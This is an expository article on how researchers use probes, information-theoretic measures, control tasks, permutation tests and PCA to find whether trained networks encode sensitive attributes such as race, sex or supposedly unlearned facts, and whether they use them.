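# Detecting sensitive information encoded in trained neural networks: probes, representation analysis and tests of use

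## What does it mean for a network to encode a sensitive attribute?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training it on examples. To turn an input into an answer, the network computes many intermediate numbers. These can contain information about a person that nobody asked for, such as a patient's race or a job applicant's sex, even after developers have tried to delete it. Researchers most often look for this information with a probe, a separate classifier trained to predict it from the intermediate numbers. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, and takes much of its vocabulary from research on fairness and privacy.

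### Layers, activations and directions

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and outputs a new list for the next layer. In a network that detects diseases in chest X-rays, the first list holds the brightness of the pixels and the last holds a score for each disease. The lists in between are called activations, and a layer's activations for one input are its representation of that input.

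A list of a thousand numbers is also a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is another list of the same length, v, and the position of an input along it is a weighted sum of its activations h:

v·h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v₁₀₀₀h₁₀₀₀

One point can lie far along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, whose representation lies far along the directions for "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak". A common method for finding a direction uses only averages. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied race and gender in hiring decisions by language models. They averaged a layer's activations over texts about one group, did the same for the other group, and subtracted. After some rescaling, the difference gives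 a direction from one group's average to the other's.

The best-known example of a direction dates from 2013, when researchers found that a language model's vector for "queen" lay close to its vector for "king" plus a fixed male-to-female vector. Such regularities hold less widely than this example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one popular set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one. Some features do not lie along a line. Several language models, for example, place the days of the week on a circle. A probe can also miss information in the activations if researchers describe the feature differently from how the network encodes it. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, researchers first used probes that read a weighted sum of the activations to tell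 black stones from white, with only 62 to 75% accuracy. Probes of the same kind told the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99% accuracy.

A representation is frozen when the weights that produce it stay fixed throughout the analysis. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a probe g maps f_l(x), the representation of input x at layer l, to a prediction of some property of x. Training changes only g. If the network's weights could change too, training might add the property to a representation that did not encode it before.

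### The sensitive attribute in three cases

In fairness research, a sensitive attribute is a variable, usually written A, that records which group a person belongs to. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, lists race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth among the categories that United States law protects. The term can also cover anything else a model should not reveal or rely on, such as private records or hazardous knowledge.

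A hospital might train a network to find disease in chest X-rays without ever supplying the patients' race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict race from X-rays, with great success. They define race as a social, political and legal construct and rely on what patients report about themselves. Their result shows that the images contain information about race, but not whether a network trained only to find disease would retain it, because their networks were trained to predict race. Testing that requires training a network on disease, freezing its weights, and then checking whether race can be predicted from its internal representations.

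The second case is a language model that screens job applications after the employer has removed names and pronouns from them. The question is whether the model's activations still separate women's applications from men's.

In the third, a developer has trained a language model to forget a fact, which is called unlearning. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a collection of news articles: the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, which was 2005. After one unlearning method, the model answered 2004, but a decoder trained on the activations three layers before the last still produced 2005.

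In the first two cases, the X-ray or résumé itself contains clues to race or sex. But the question about the party doesn't contain the year, so a correct answer must come from the weights unless the decoder guessed it.

### Why leaving the attribute out does not keep it out

A model can discriminate on race even if the race column is deleted from its data, because other columns can stand in for it. The Stanford MSE 125 course notes *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* call the opposite belief a folk theory. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls deleting the attribute "fairness through blindness" and describes how it fails. A lender who wants to avoid a group can use some other test that gives practically the same result as testing for membership. The paper's historical example is redlining, the practice of denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods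 because their residents are poor or people of colour. Its more recent example is Facebook, where deleting the entries for a man's sex and sexual preference would almost surely not hide that he is gay, because his male friends' preferences predict his own. A stand-in can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows it exists.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines redundant encodings as "ways of predicting protected attributes from other features".

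None of those features has to predict the attribute well on its own. *Classification* mentions visits to the website Pinterest, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female in the United States. Suppose a browsing history yields n such features, which are independent and normally distributed within each of two equally large groups, and the group averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each feature. The best possible guess of a person's group is then right with probability Φ(0.1√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 54% for one feature, 84% for a hundred and 98% for four hundred. Real features carry overlapping information, so accuracy usually rises more slowly.

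A few stronger clues can do the same. Suppose half the residents of a town belong to an ethnic group. One postcode is twice as common among members as among other residents, one surname is five times as common, and one hobby is twice as common. If the clues are independent within each group, the odds that a person with all three is a member are 2 × 5 × 2, or 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. Without the surname, the odds are still 4 to 1.

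*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could guess ethnicity and gender from synthetic résumés for jobs in Singapore that carried no explicit identifiers. The researchers added lines about languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that fit the stereotype of one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders. They scored the guesses by macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight and reaches 1 for perfect guessing. For Gemini 3 Flash, the score for gender was 0.47 with languages alone, and rose to 0.77 when activities were added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. The score for ethnicity was about 0.97 or higher with languages alone.

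The experiment does not show that deleting the language line hides ethnicity, because it always removed languages last and so never tested the other lines without them. Those lines included mosque volunteering and a kompang ensemble, a Malay drumming group. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical markers, so ordinary résumés probably reveal less about ethnicity.

A layer's activations are a function of the input, so they can contain no more information about a patient's race than the pixels do. But training does not generally make the network discard the clues in the input, and it sometimes favors combining them. *Classification* describes a hypothetical start-up that predicts income from DNA. DNA reveals ancestry, and ancestry correlates with income in some countries, so the trained model can end up containing an ancestry classifier that nobody requested, because it improves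 accuracy. Several separate directions in a layer may each be enough to recover the attribute, so it can still be recovered after one direction is deleted, just as it can be inferred from postcodes after surnames are removed from a dataset.

A correlated feature, or proxy, predicts the attribute in the data at hand although the attribute does not cause it. Suppose one hospital treats mostly Black patients and its X-ray machine stamps a marker in the corner of each image. A probe for race could score well by detecting the marker, but it would fail on images from other hospitals. Most real cases are less clear-cut. Karvonen and Marks added college affiliations to anonymised résumés, comparing two historically Black institutions, Howard and Morehouse, with two predominantly White ones, Georgetown and Emory. They acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige, region or academic focus. A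 probe that distinguishes the two sets of résumés might therefore be detecting any of these.

### Decodable, the attribute itself, and used

In the loosest sense, a network encodes an attribute if its internal states depend statistically on that attribute. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, describes this broad usage for the word "represent". By that standard, a heart rate represents excitement, and an X-ray represents race before any network has processed it. Stricter usages also consider the format of the information. The signals that leave the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but a simple weighted sum can recover it only after much further processing. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026), a paper on auditing a drone-recognition benchmark,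 draws the same distinction formally. Encoding requires only that the activations and the attribute share some information, while decodability is defined relative to a stated family of probes and a tolerated error.

When researchers report that a network "encodes race", then, they may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it would take to show it | What is not enough |
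|---|---|---|
| The attribute is decodable from the activations | A probe of a stated kind beats chance on people whose data played no part in its training | A high score on the probe's own training examples |
| The probe reads the attribute itself, not a correlate | The score holds when the groups are matched on the suspected correlates, or in new data where the correlation is absent | A high score on data in which attribute and correlate go together |
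| The model uses the attribute | An edit that changes the attribute's encoding, and nothing else, changes the output | A high probe score, however high |

A probe that seems to decode an attribute may instead decode a correlate, even when the attribute is harmless. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe that appears to find grammatical categories in a language model but may instead recognise individual words, from which the category follows. This distinction is harder to define for race in X-rays. If race is a social category that patients report, an image cannot contain race itself, so a probe must be reading some physical or technical trace. Researchers can rule out particular correlates, such as body mass or the make of the scanner, but their conclusion depends on which correlates they thought to check.

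A network can encode an attribute without using it. Su and Zhang prove this with a representation made of two independent numbers. Suppose one is the patient's sex, the other measures a shadow on the lung, and the diagnosis depends only on whether the second number is positive. A probe can read the patient's sex perfectly, but changing that number never changes the diagnosis. Something similar can happen in large networks, where, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, information may be "leftover" from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites similar work on human vision, in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it.

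Su and Zhang define a network's use of an attribute by changing the attribute itself from one value to another and comparing the network's outputs. A simulator can vary a drone's speed in this way, but nobody can vary a patient's race. Researchers therefore edit the network's activations instead, and their conclusions depend heavily on whether the edit changes only the encoded attribute.

### Who asks, and what they need to know

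Fairness auditors want to know whether a decision depends on a protected attribute. *Blind Justice* (2018) assumes a regulator, such as a data protection authority or an anti-discrimination agency, that checks a model against a fairness constraint and issues a certificate if it passes. For such an auditor, a decodable attribute is a reason to check whether the model uses it, because the harm comes from that use.

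Decodability alone is a danger when an organisation shares embeddings, which are representations passed on as data. For example, a hospital might send a partner the activations for its scans instead of the scans themselves. The recipient can train a probe on these embeddings. A correct guess about a patient's race or a speaker's identity breaches privacy even if the probe relies on a correlate.

Developers who must honour deletion requests need to know whether anything of the deleted record remains in the weights. A successful probe is weaker evidence of this than it appears. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) examined classifiers after the removal of a whole class of training examples and found that a simple probe could still separate the "forgotten" class by its activations. The probe could also do this in a network that had never been trained on that class, so there it must have relied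 on features the network learned from other data.

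## How does a probe read an attribute, and how is its score checked?

To test whether a frozen X-ray network encodes patients' race, a researcher collects images from patients who have reported their race, chooses a layer of the network, trains a simple classifier to predict race from that layer's activations, and tests it on a separate set of patients. A careless choice at any of these steps can produce a high score when the layer contains no information about race, or a low score when it contains a lot.

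### Training and testing the probe

The researcher first divides the patients into three sets, one for training the probe, one for choosing its settings and one for the final test. Dividing by patient rather than by image is important because many patients have several X-rays, and X-rays of the same chest look alike. If one is in the training set and another is in the test set, a probe can learn to recognise the patient and repeat the label. Suppose 60% of the test images come from patients who also appear in the training set. A probe that recognises all of these patients, and guesses between two equally common racial groups for the rest, is right on 80% of the test images without having found any general sign of race.

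Next, the researcher runs every image through the network and saves the activations at one layer. With a language model, the researcher must also choose how to represent a whole text as one list of activations, because the model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate list for each token at every layer. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), which probes for the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, uses the activations at the last token, either from one layer or from all layers joined into one long list. The models in that study process text from left to right, so only the last position can draw on the whole sentence. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) instead had their larger probe learn how much weight to give each layer and each token in a phrase. Learned weights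 let the probe use relevant information from any of these layers or tokens, but they also make the probe more powerful, which makes its score harder to interpret.

The usual probe is logistic regression. It computes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability:

p(Z = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here Z is the attribute (the A of fairness research), coded as 0 or 1, h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training searches for the w and b that minimise

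−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(zᵢ | hᵢ) + α‖w‖²

The first term is small when the probe assigns high probabilities to the true labels of the N training examples. The second term penalises large weights. The researcher chooses α by trying several values on the second group of patients. A good fit to the training patients does not by itself show that the layer encodes the attribute. If a layer has at least as many activations as there are training examples, some weighted sum will almost always reproduce any set of labels perfectly, including random ones.

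A common alternative is a small neural network, which can detect patterns that no single weighted sum can, such as one group's activations forming a ring around the other's.

The simplest score is accuracy on the test patients, but it is misleading when one group is much larger than the other. Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether two phrases refer to the same thing. On a network with random weights, every probe scored 78.33%. Always giving the more common answer would produce the same score, which is far above the 50% expected from a coin toss. The AUROC avoids this problem by measuring the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random member of the group than to a random non-member. Guessing therefore yields 0.5 regardless of the sizes of the groups.

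A score from a few hundred patients is also uncertain, and the bootstrap is one way to measure that uncertainty. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses it for probes that detect unsafe prompts. The researchers drew 2,474 prompts at random from the 2,474 they had scored, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result. They did this 1,000 times and reported the range of the middle 950 values. In a medical study, each draw should pick patients, together with all their images, because two images of one patient are not independent evidence.

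The choice of unit of analysis can determine whether a result is statistically significant. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, studied how the language model Mistral-7B represents demographic groups. One experiment had 240 test items from only 12 pairs of groups. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect, was 0.0005 when Robbani treated the items as independent and 0.12 when the 12 pairs were the units.

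### What a score proves about the representation

Information theory can turn a probe's score into a guarantee about how much information the activations contain about an attribute. The entropy of the attribute Z, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), measures how uncertain its value is before seeing the activations. An attribute that splits patients into two equal groups has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that 10% of patients share has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The mutual information I(Z;R) is how many bits of this uncertainty the representation R removes.

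Calculating it exactly would require the true probability of the attribute for every possible representation, which nobody has. But a probe's probabilities can stand in for the true ones. For each test patient, take −log₂ of the probability that the probe assigned to the patient's actual group. This costs 0.15 bits if the probability was 90%, 1 bit if it was 50% and 6.6 bits if it was 1%. The average over patients is the probe's cross-entropy. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, use it to set a lower bound:

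I(Z;R) ≥ H(Z) − cross-entropy

If the attribute is evenly split and the probe's cross-entropy on unseen patients is 0.6 bits, the representation contains at least 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 bits of information about the attribute.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, write out what the inequality leaves open:

cross-entropy = H(Z) − I(Z;R) + KL

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and is never negative. If the cross-entropy is 0.6 bits and the probe is perfect, the representation holds exactly 0.4 bits of information about the attribute. If the probe's own error accounts for 0.3 of those 0.6 bits, the representation holds 0.7 bits. A poor probe can therefore make the bound too low but, apart from sampling error, not too high. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers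 who want to measure how much information a representation contains should use the best probe they can train, however complex.

The same equation complicates comparisons between layers. If the cross-entropy is 0.5 bits at one layer and 0.6 at another, the first layer may contain more information about the attribute, or the probe may fit that layer better.

An accurate probe can still give a bound of zero, because cross-entropy heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose a probe is right about 80% of patients but always assigns 99.9% to its answer. Its cross-entropy is 1.99 bits, worse than ignoring the activations. Lowering its stated confidence to 80% reduces the cross-entropy to 0.72 bits and raises the bound to 0.28 bits. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) probed five variants of a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images, looking for the letter of the correct answer. All five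 probes beat a control with random labels by more than 25 percentage points, but for three of them the cross-entropy was higher than the entropy of the answers, so the bound was zero.

### The objection that the input already contains everything

The rule that activations contain no more information than the input has a stronger form for language models such as BERT, which Pimentel and colleagues prove. They assume that no two sentences produce exactly the same activations. Anyone with unlimited computing power could then work back from the activations to the sentence, S, so the activations must contain at least as much information as the sentence. The two amounts are therefore equal:

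I(Z;S) ≥ I(Z;BERT(S)) ≥ I(Z;S)

A perfect probe would get the same score from the sentence itself, from any layer that preserves all the information in it, and from an untrained network that gives different sentences different activations. With such a probe, finding that a language model "encodes" applicants' sex would show only that their résumés contain that information. Image networks may give different inputs the same activations, so their activations can contain less information than the pixels.

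When a probe tests for facts that a model was supposed to forget, such as the dates of events, each question has one right answer. A probe that had memorised the answers could therefore decode the date from the question alone.

An experiment by Pimentel and colleagues shows that real probes can miss information that a perfect probe would extract. In eleven languages, they trained probes to predict a word's part of speech, either from the activations of a multilingual BERT or from fastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's activations reveal which word is present, so in theory they are at least as informative as fastText's vectors. In English, the probes did predict better from BERT, with a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits against 0.39 for fastText. But in six of the eleven languages, predictions from BERT were no better than those from fastText, and in Turkish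 they were clearly worse, at 0.36 bits against 0.23. The probes had too little training data to extract everything the activations contained.

Scores like these measure how easily a probe can extract an attribute. Saying that a network "encodes" an attribute distinguishes it from other networks only if "encodes" means something like "makes easy to extract". Pimentel and colleagues accept this reading but point out that ease of extraction is hard to define. They leave the definition to others, and two definitions appeared the same year.

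### Usable information

The first limits who is doing the extracting. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from an intercepted message in code. By the usual measure, it contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the decoded text, because unlimited computation could break the code. For a reader who cannot break it, it contains almost none. They therefore fix a family V of allowed predictors, such as all logistic regressions, and define V-information as

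I_V(R → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | R)

H_V(Z | R) is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any predictor in V achieves on the attribute Z when given the representation R, and H_V(Z) is the lowest that any achieves without R. If V includes every possible function, the difference H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | R) is the ordinary mutual information between Z and R.

Unlike mutual information, V-information can grow from one layer to the next. Suppose two activations are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and a patient belongs to the group exactly when the two are equal. The activations determine the group, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But no weighted sum of them predicts the group better than a guess, so the V-information for logistic regression is zero. If a later layer outputs their product, the product alone separates the groups, and the V-information rises to 1 bit.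 *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with the theorem about inputs, because the processing makes existing information more usable without creating any.

V-information is consistent with defining "decodable" relative to a stated class of probes, and the right class depends on the question. The next layer of a network begins by forming weighted sums, so logistic regression is a reasonable guide to what that layer can easily pick up. A company that receives a hospital's embeddings can train any classifier it likes, so an auditor assessing that risk should use the strongest probe available. A probe's failure is evidence only about its own class, which matters most after an attempt to erase the attribute.

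Xu and colleagues also prove that a finite sample gives a good estimate of V-information if the family is not too complex. With N examples, the estimate is off by at most

4ℜ + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. ℜ measures how well the family can fit random noise, and B limits how extreme the logarithms of its predictions can be. The guarantee is loose in practice. Take 10,000 patients, a family that never assigns a probability below 5% (so B is about 3) and 95% confidence. The second term alone is 0.16 nats, or 0.24 bits, which is a quarter of all there is to know about an evenly split attribute. Researchers therefore usually rely on a held-out test.

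### Description length

The second definition takes into account the effort of learning to predict the labels from the representations. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender who has the representations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the representations. The sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If the labels are easy to predict from the representations, a short message is enough.

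In the version they call online coding, the sender transmits the first t₁ labels without any help, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, with the same random seed, so that their probes are identical. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to compress the next block, in which a label that the probe gave probability q costs −log₂ q bits. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all n labels have arrived. The total is

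L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their representations)

where the sum runs over the blocks after the first, and θᵢ stands for the weights of the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the blocks ended at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data. Nobody actually sends anything, and the calculation only requires training a standard probe several times on growing portions of the data.

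The following invented example has 1,600 patients, an evenly split attribute and two networks. The last two columns give the code length per label in bits.

| Labels sent | Labels the probe was trained on | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
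| Total bits | | 410 | 720 |

With 800 training examples, the probes perform equally well, so an ordinary test would show no difference between the two networks. The code lengths differ because a probe can read the attribute from network A after training on only a hundred examples. This matters for privacy because someone who obtains the activations may have labels for only a few patients.

Voita and Titov found such differences in ELMo, a language model from 2018. They probed for parts of speech and for arbitrary tags assigned to words at random. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without their context, the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). Yet the online code was 302 kilobits long for the arbitrary tags and 173 for the real ones. A second method, which also counts the complexity of the probe, gave 267 kilobits for the arbitrary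 tags and 163 for the real ones. This method removes unneeded units from the probe during training. The probe for parts of speech kept 33 and 49 units in its two hidden layers, while the one for arbitrary tags kept 214 and 137.

### Control tasks and selectivity

The arbitrary tags come from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Hewitt and Liang worried that a probe might succeed by learning the task itself, with little help from the representation. To measure this, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with language, so a probe can only predict them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call predicting these tags a control task, and they define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy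 on the control task. Their results for the first layer of ELMo above the word vectors were as follows:

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| The same, with a much narrower hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

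The small network was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on real parts of speech, but far better at memorising arbitrary labels. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did not curb this memorising. Narrowing the hidden layer reduced it with almost no loss of accuracy on real parts of speech.

Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity favours probes that memorise poorly, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. They also see no real difference between a probe that learns a task and a representation that encodes the answer, because no probe can predict unseen cases from information the representation lacks. The second objection is right about mutual information, but it leaves open how much of the computation needed to predict the attribute the network has already done, which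 is what Hewitt and Liang wanted to know.

Li and colleagues found that control accuracy depends on the representation, not only on the power of the probe. They ran the control task on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. On the random copy, the accuracy of a small neural-network probe fell from 69.6% to 45.7%, and that of logistic regression from 48.8% to 35.8%. Control accuracy evidently depends in part on how easily a probe can recognise individual words in the activations. Selectivity can therefore fall because a network makes words easier to recognise, even if it encodes parts of speech just as well.

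Pimentel and colleagues proposed an alternative that keeps the labels but removes information from the representation, for instance by replacing each word's activations with a fixed vector for that word. Zhu and Rudzicz show mathematically that, with ideal randomisation, the two approaches have nearly the same error if both use cross-entropy. They also trained probes with more than 10,000 settings in three languages and report that the two criteria "highly agree". The evidence for this agreement is weak, because the rank correlations between the criteria were 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Zhu and Rudzicz consider these correlations high because they are similar to those between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion, but that suggests all these measures are unreliable guides to choosing a probe.

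For sensitive attributes, a control task assigns random labels to people instead of words. For example, a researcher can give each patient a random label and use it for all of that patient's images. Hewitt and Liang note that accuracy on a control task can exceed chance only for words that occur in both the training and the test data, and the same holds for patients. If no patient is in both sets, every probe should therefore score at chance on this control, and a higher score is a sign that some patients are in both. Splitting by person does not prevent all memorisation, however. Many applicants attend the same college, so a probe for race could memorise colleges, and a researcher could measure how well it does so by assigning random labels to colleges.

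### Comparing with simpler explanations

Probing and several other interpretability methods can produce plausible findings even on networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and found regions whose signals appeared to predict social emotions. The paper argues that researchers should test each finding against explicit alternative explanations.

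An untrained network is one such alternative, since it has learned nothing but still passes on much of its input. Li and colleagues' small-network probe identified parts of speech with 47.9% accuracy from a GPT-2 with random weights, compared with 12.6% for always choosing the most common tag. Accuracy rose to 94.0% with the trained GPT-2, and only this further rise is due to what the model learned.

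Probes sometimes score almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, a linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy on the second layer of ELMo and 96.3% on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors. The selectivities were further apart, at 31.4 and 20.6 points, which suggests that the probe on the trained layer relied less on recognising individual words. Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In one of Voita and Titov's comparisons, accuracy on parts of speech was 97.8% with trained layers and 95.7% with random ones, while the online codes were 192 and 294 kilobits long.

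If a probe scores just as well on an untrained network, training did not introduce the attribute, but sharing the trained network's activations is still a privacy risk.

A probe may also score well because the attribute is obvious from the input. To test this, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trains a classifier on the text alone. The classifier is a logistic regression on how often each word occurs in a prompt, with rare words given more weight. It uses the same data split as the probe and differs only in using word counts instead of activations. For anonymised résumés, such a baseline would show how well words like "sorority" predict an applicant's sex without the language model.

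It is tempting to subtract the baseline's score from the probe's, but this can hide information. Suppose the word counts reveal the sex of one half of the applicants and the activations reveal the sex of the other half. Each provides 0.5 bits, so the difference is zero, although together they reveal everyone's sex. *Conditional probing* (2021) avoids this by training two probes. One receives the baseline B and a list of zeros, the other the baseline and the representation, and the measure is the difference in their cross-entropy:

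I_V(R → Z | B) = H_V(Z | B) − H_V(Z | B, R)

In this example, the result is 0.5 bits. Both probes have the baseline, so the representation earns nothing for repeating it.

The last routine check is to shuffle the labels among the examples and retrain the probe. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for thirteen language models, with probes that sorted the state of retrieved evidence into three classes. Accuracy was between 69% and 91% with the real labels and averaged 33% with shuffled ones, which is chance for three classes. High accuracy with shuffled labels would have meant an error in the procedure, such as test examples leaking into the training set.

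Shuffling the labels cannot show whether a probe reads the intended attribute or a feature correlated with it, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to both. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) probed language models for correctness in medical question answering. The AUROC was 0.71 to 0.77 with real labels and averaged 0.488 with shuffled ones, and the paper concludes that the probe reads correctness and not "spurious structure". But if the correct answers were longer, a probe that measured length would also fall to chance when the labels were shuffled.

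### Correcting for the search for the best location

The shuffled labels in that medical study gave scores above 0.488 when the researchers took the best layer for each combination of model and writing style. The AUROC then averaged about 0.56 and reached 0.622 in one case, although the labels were meaningless. Someone who searched the layers and reported only the best score could mistake this for a weak but real signal.

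The more layers or probes a researcher tests, the higher the best score tends to be by chance alone. If 32 layers contain no information about an attribute and the tests are independent, there is an 81% chance that at least one passes the usual 5% significance threshold. If 1,000 independent probes only guess, and each is tested on 200 patients, the best will be right about 61% of the time.

Robbani measured this effect in Mistral-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. For groups such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29, Robbani compared how far apart the groups are in a head's activations with how far apart their answers are in real surveys. The score is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, and picking the best of many heads inflates it just as it inflates a probe's accuracy. Robbani then shuffled the pairing between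 the survey groups and the model's groups and again picked the best head, 2,000 times for each of six kinds of group. With shuffled pairings, the best head's correlation averaged 0.21 to 0.32, depending on the kind of group, and one shuffle in twenty exceeded a threshold between 0.34 and 0.46. A correlation of 0.4 could therefore easily be noise when it comes from the best of 1,024 heads, although it would be impressive for a head chosen in advance.

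This procedure is called a max-statistic permutation test. For probes, it works like this:

1. Train and test a probe at every location, and note the best score.
2. Shuffle the attribute among the patients, so that all images of one patient keep a common label.
3. Train and test probes at every location with this same shuffle, and note the best score again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Count how often the best score from shuffled labels equals or beats the real one. Add one to this count and to the number of shuffles, and divide the first by the second to get the p-value.

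The test is fair because the shuffled data have as many chances as the real data to produce a high score by luck. With 2,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0005. The simpler Bonferroni correction multiplies the best location's p-value by the number of locations. This is too strict when neighbouring layers give similar results, because similar tests offer fewer chances for luck than the same number of independent tests. The shuffle test preserves these similarities by using the same shuffle for all locations. With 32 layers, 2,000 shuffles require training 64,000 probes, though logistic regressions are quick to train.

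In Robbani's study, the real maximum exceeded the noise threshold for all six kinds of group. The weakest result was for race combined with religion (p = 0.0155).

A low p-value shows that at least one location carries a signal, but the highest score still overestimates the signal's strength. To get a fairer estimate, a researcher can choose the location on one part of the data and score it on another. Robbani did this in two ways, by holding out one of four wordings of the prompt and by splitting the groups in half. For age combined with political party, the best correlation fell from 0.74 to about 0.6. For race combined with religion, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32. The choice of head was also unstable in that case, since no head was chosen in more than 22 of 200 random splits.

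Small differences in probe scores between layers also call for caution, because the ranking can change with the random seed. Voita and Titov found that ELMo's first layer scored 97.48% and its second 97.31% with one seed, but 97.38% and 97.48% with another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends repeating the analysis with several seeds and data splits, and reporting the trend across layers as well as the peak.

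A researcher who names one location before seeing any scores does not need to correct for searching across locations. But it can be hard to be sure that the choice was made in advance. Robbani tested one head this way for all six kinds of group, but discloses that the head had first attracted attention by repeatedly appearing among the top ten.

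## What can other analyses of representations reveal that a probe does not?

To train a probe, a researcher must first choose an attribute and label examples of it. The result is a single score, which does not show where the groups lie relative to one another, which parts of the network produce the signal, or what else about a person the layer contains. Other methods can show some of this, but most detect a known attribute less reliably than a plain probe.

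### Plots of the activations

Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces a layer's activations to a few numbers per input, which a researcher can plot. It first finds the direction along which the activations vary most, which is the unit vector v that maximises the variance of v·h, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. A related method, t-SNE, places the inputs on a flat map so that those with similar activations are close together. Neither method uses labels, so the researcher adds them afterwards by colouring each point according to the person's group.

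Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, applied both methods to a foundation model for chest X-rays, a network that other developers can use as the starting point for their own disease detectors. They compared it with a conventional network trained to detect diseases, using X-rays from 3,000 patients (1,000 Asian, 1,000 Black and 1,000 White), with the groups balanced for age and disease. Men and women were visibly shifted apart along all four leading PCA directions in the foundation model, while there was no obvious separation in the conventional network.

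The researchers checked these impressions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two groups' cumulative distributions, focusing on the first three directions, which mainly captured disease. Of 12 comparisons by sex and race, 10 showed statistically significant differences in the foundation model and 4 in the conventional one. The PCA results show that sex and race vary along the same directions as disease, where a disease detector could easily pick them up. A probe for sex would not have revealed this overlap, because it can draw on information about sex from anywhere in the activations.

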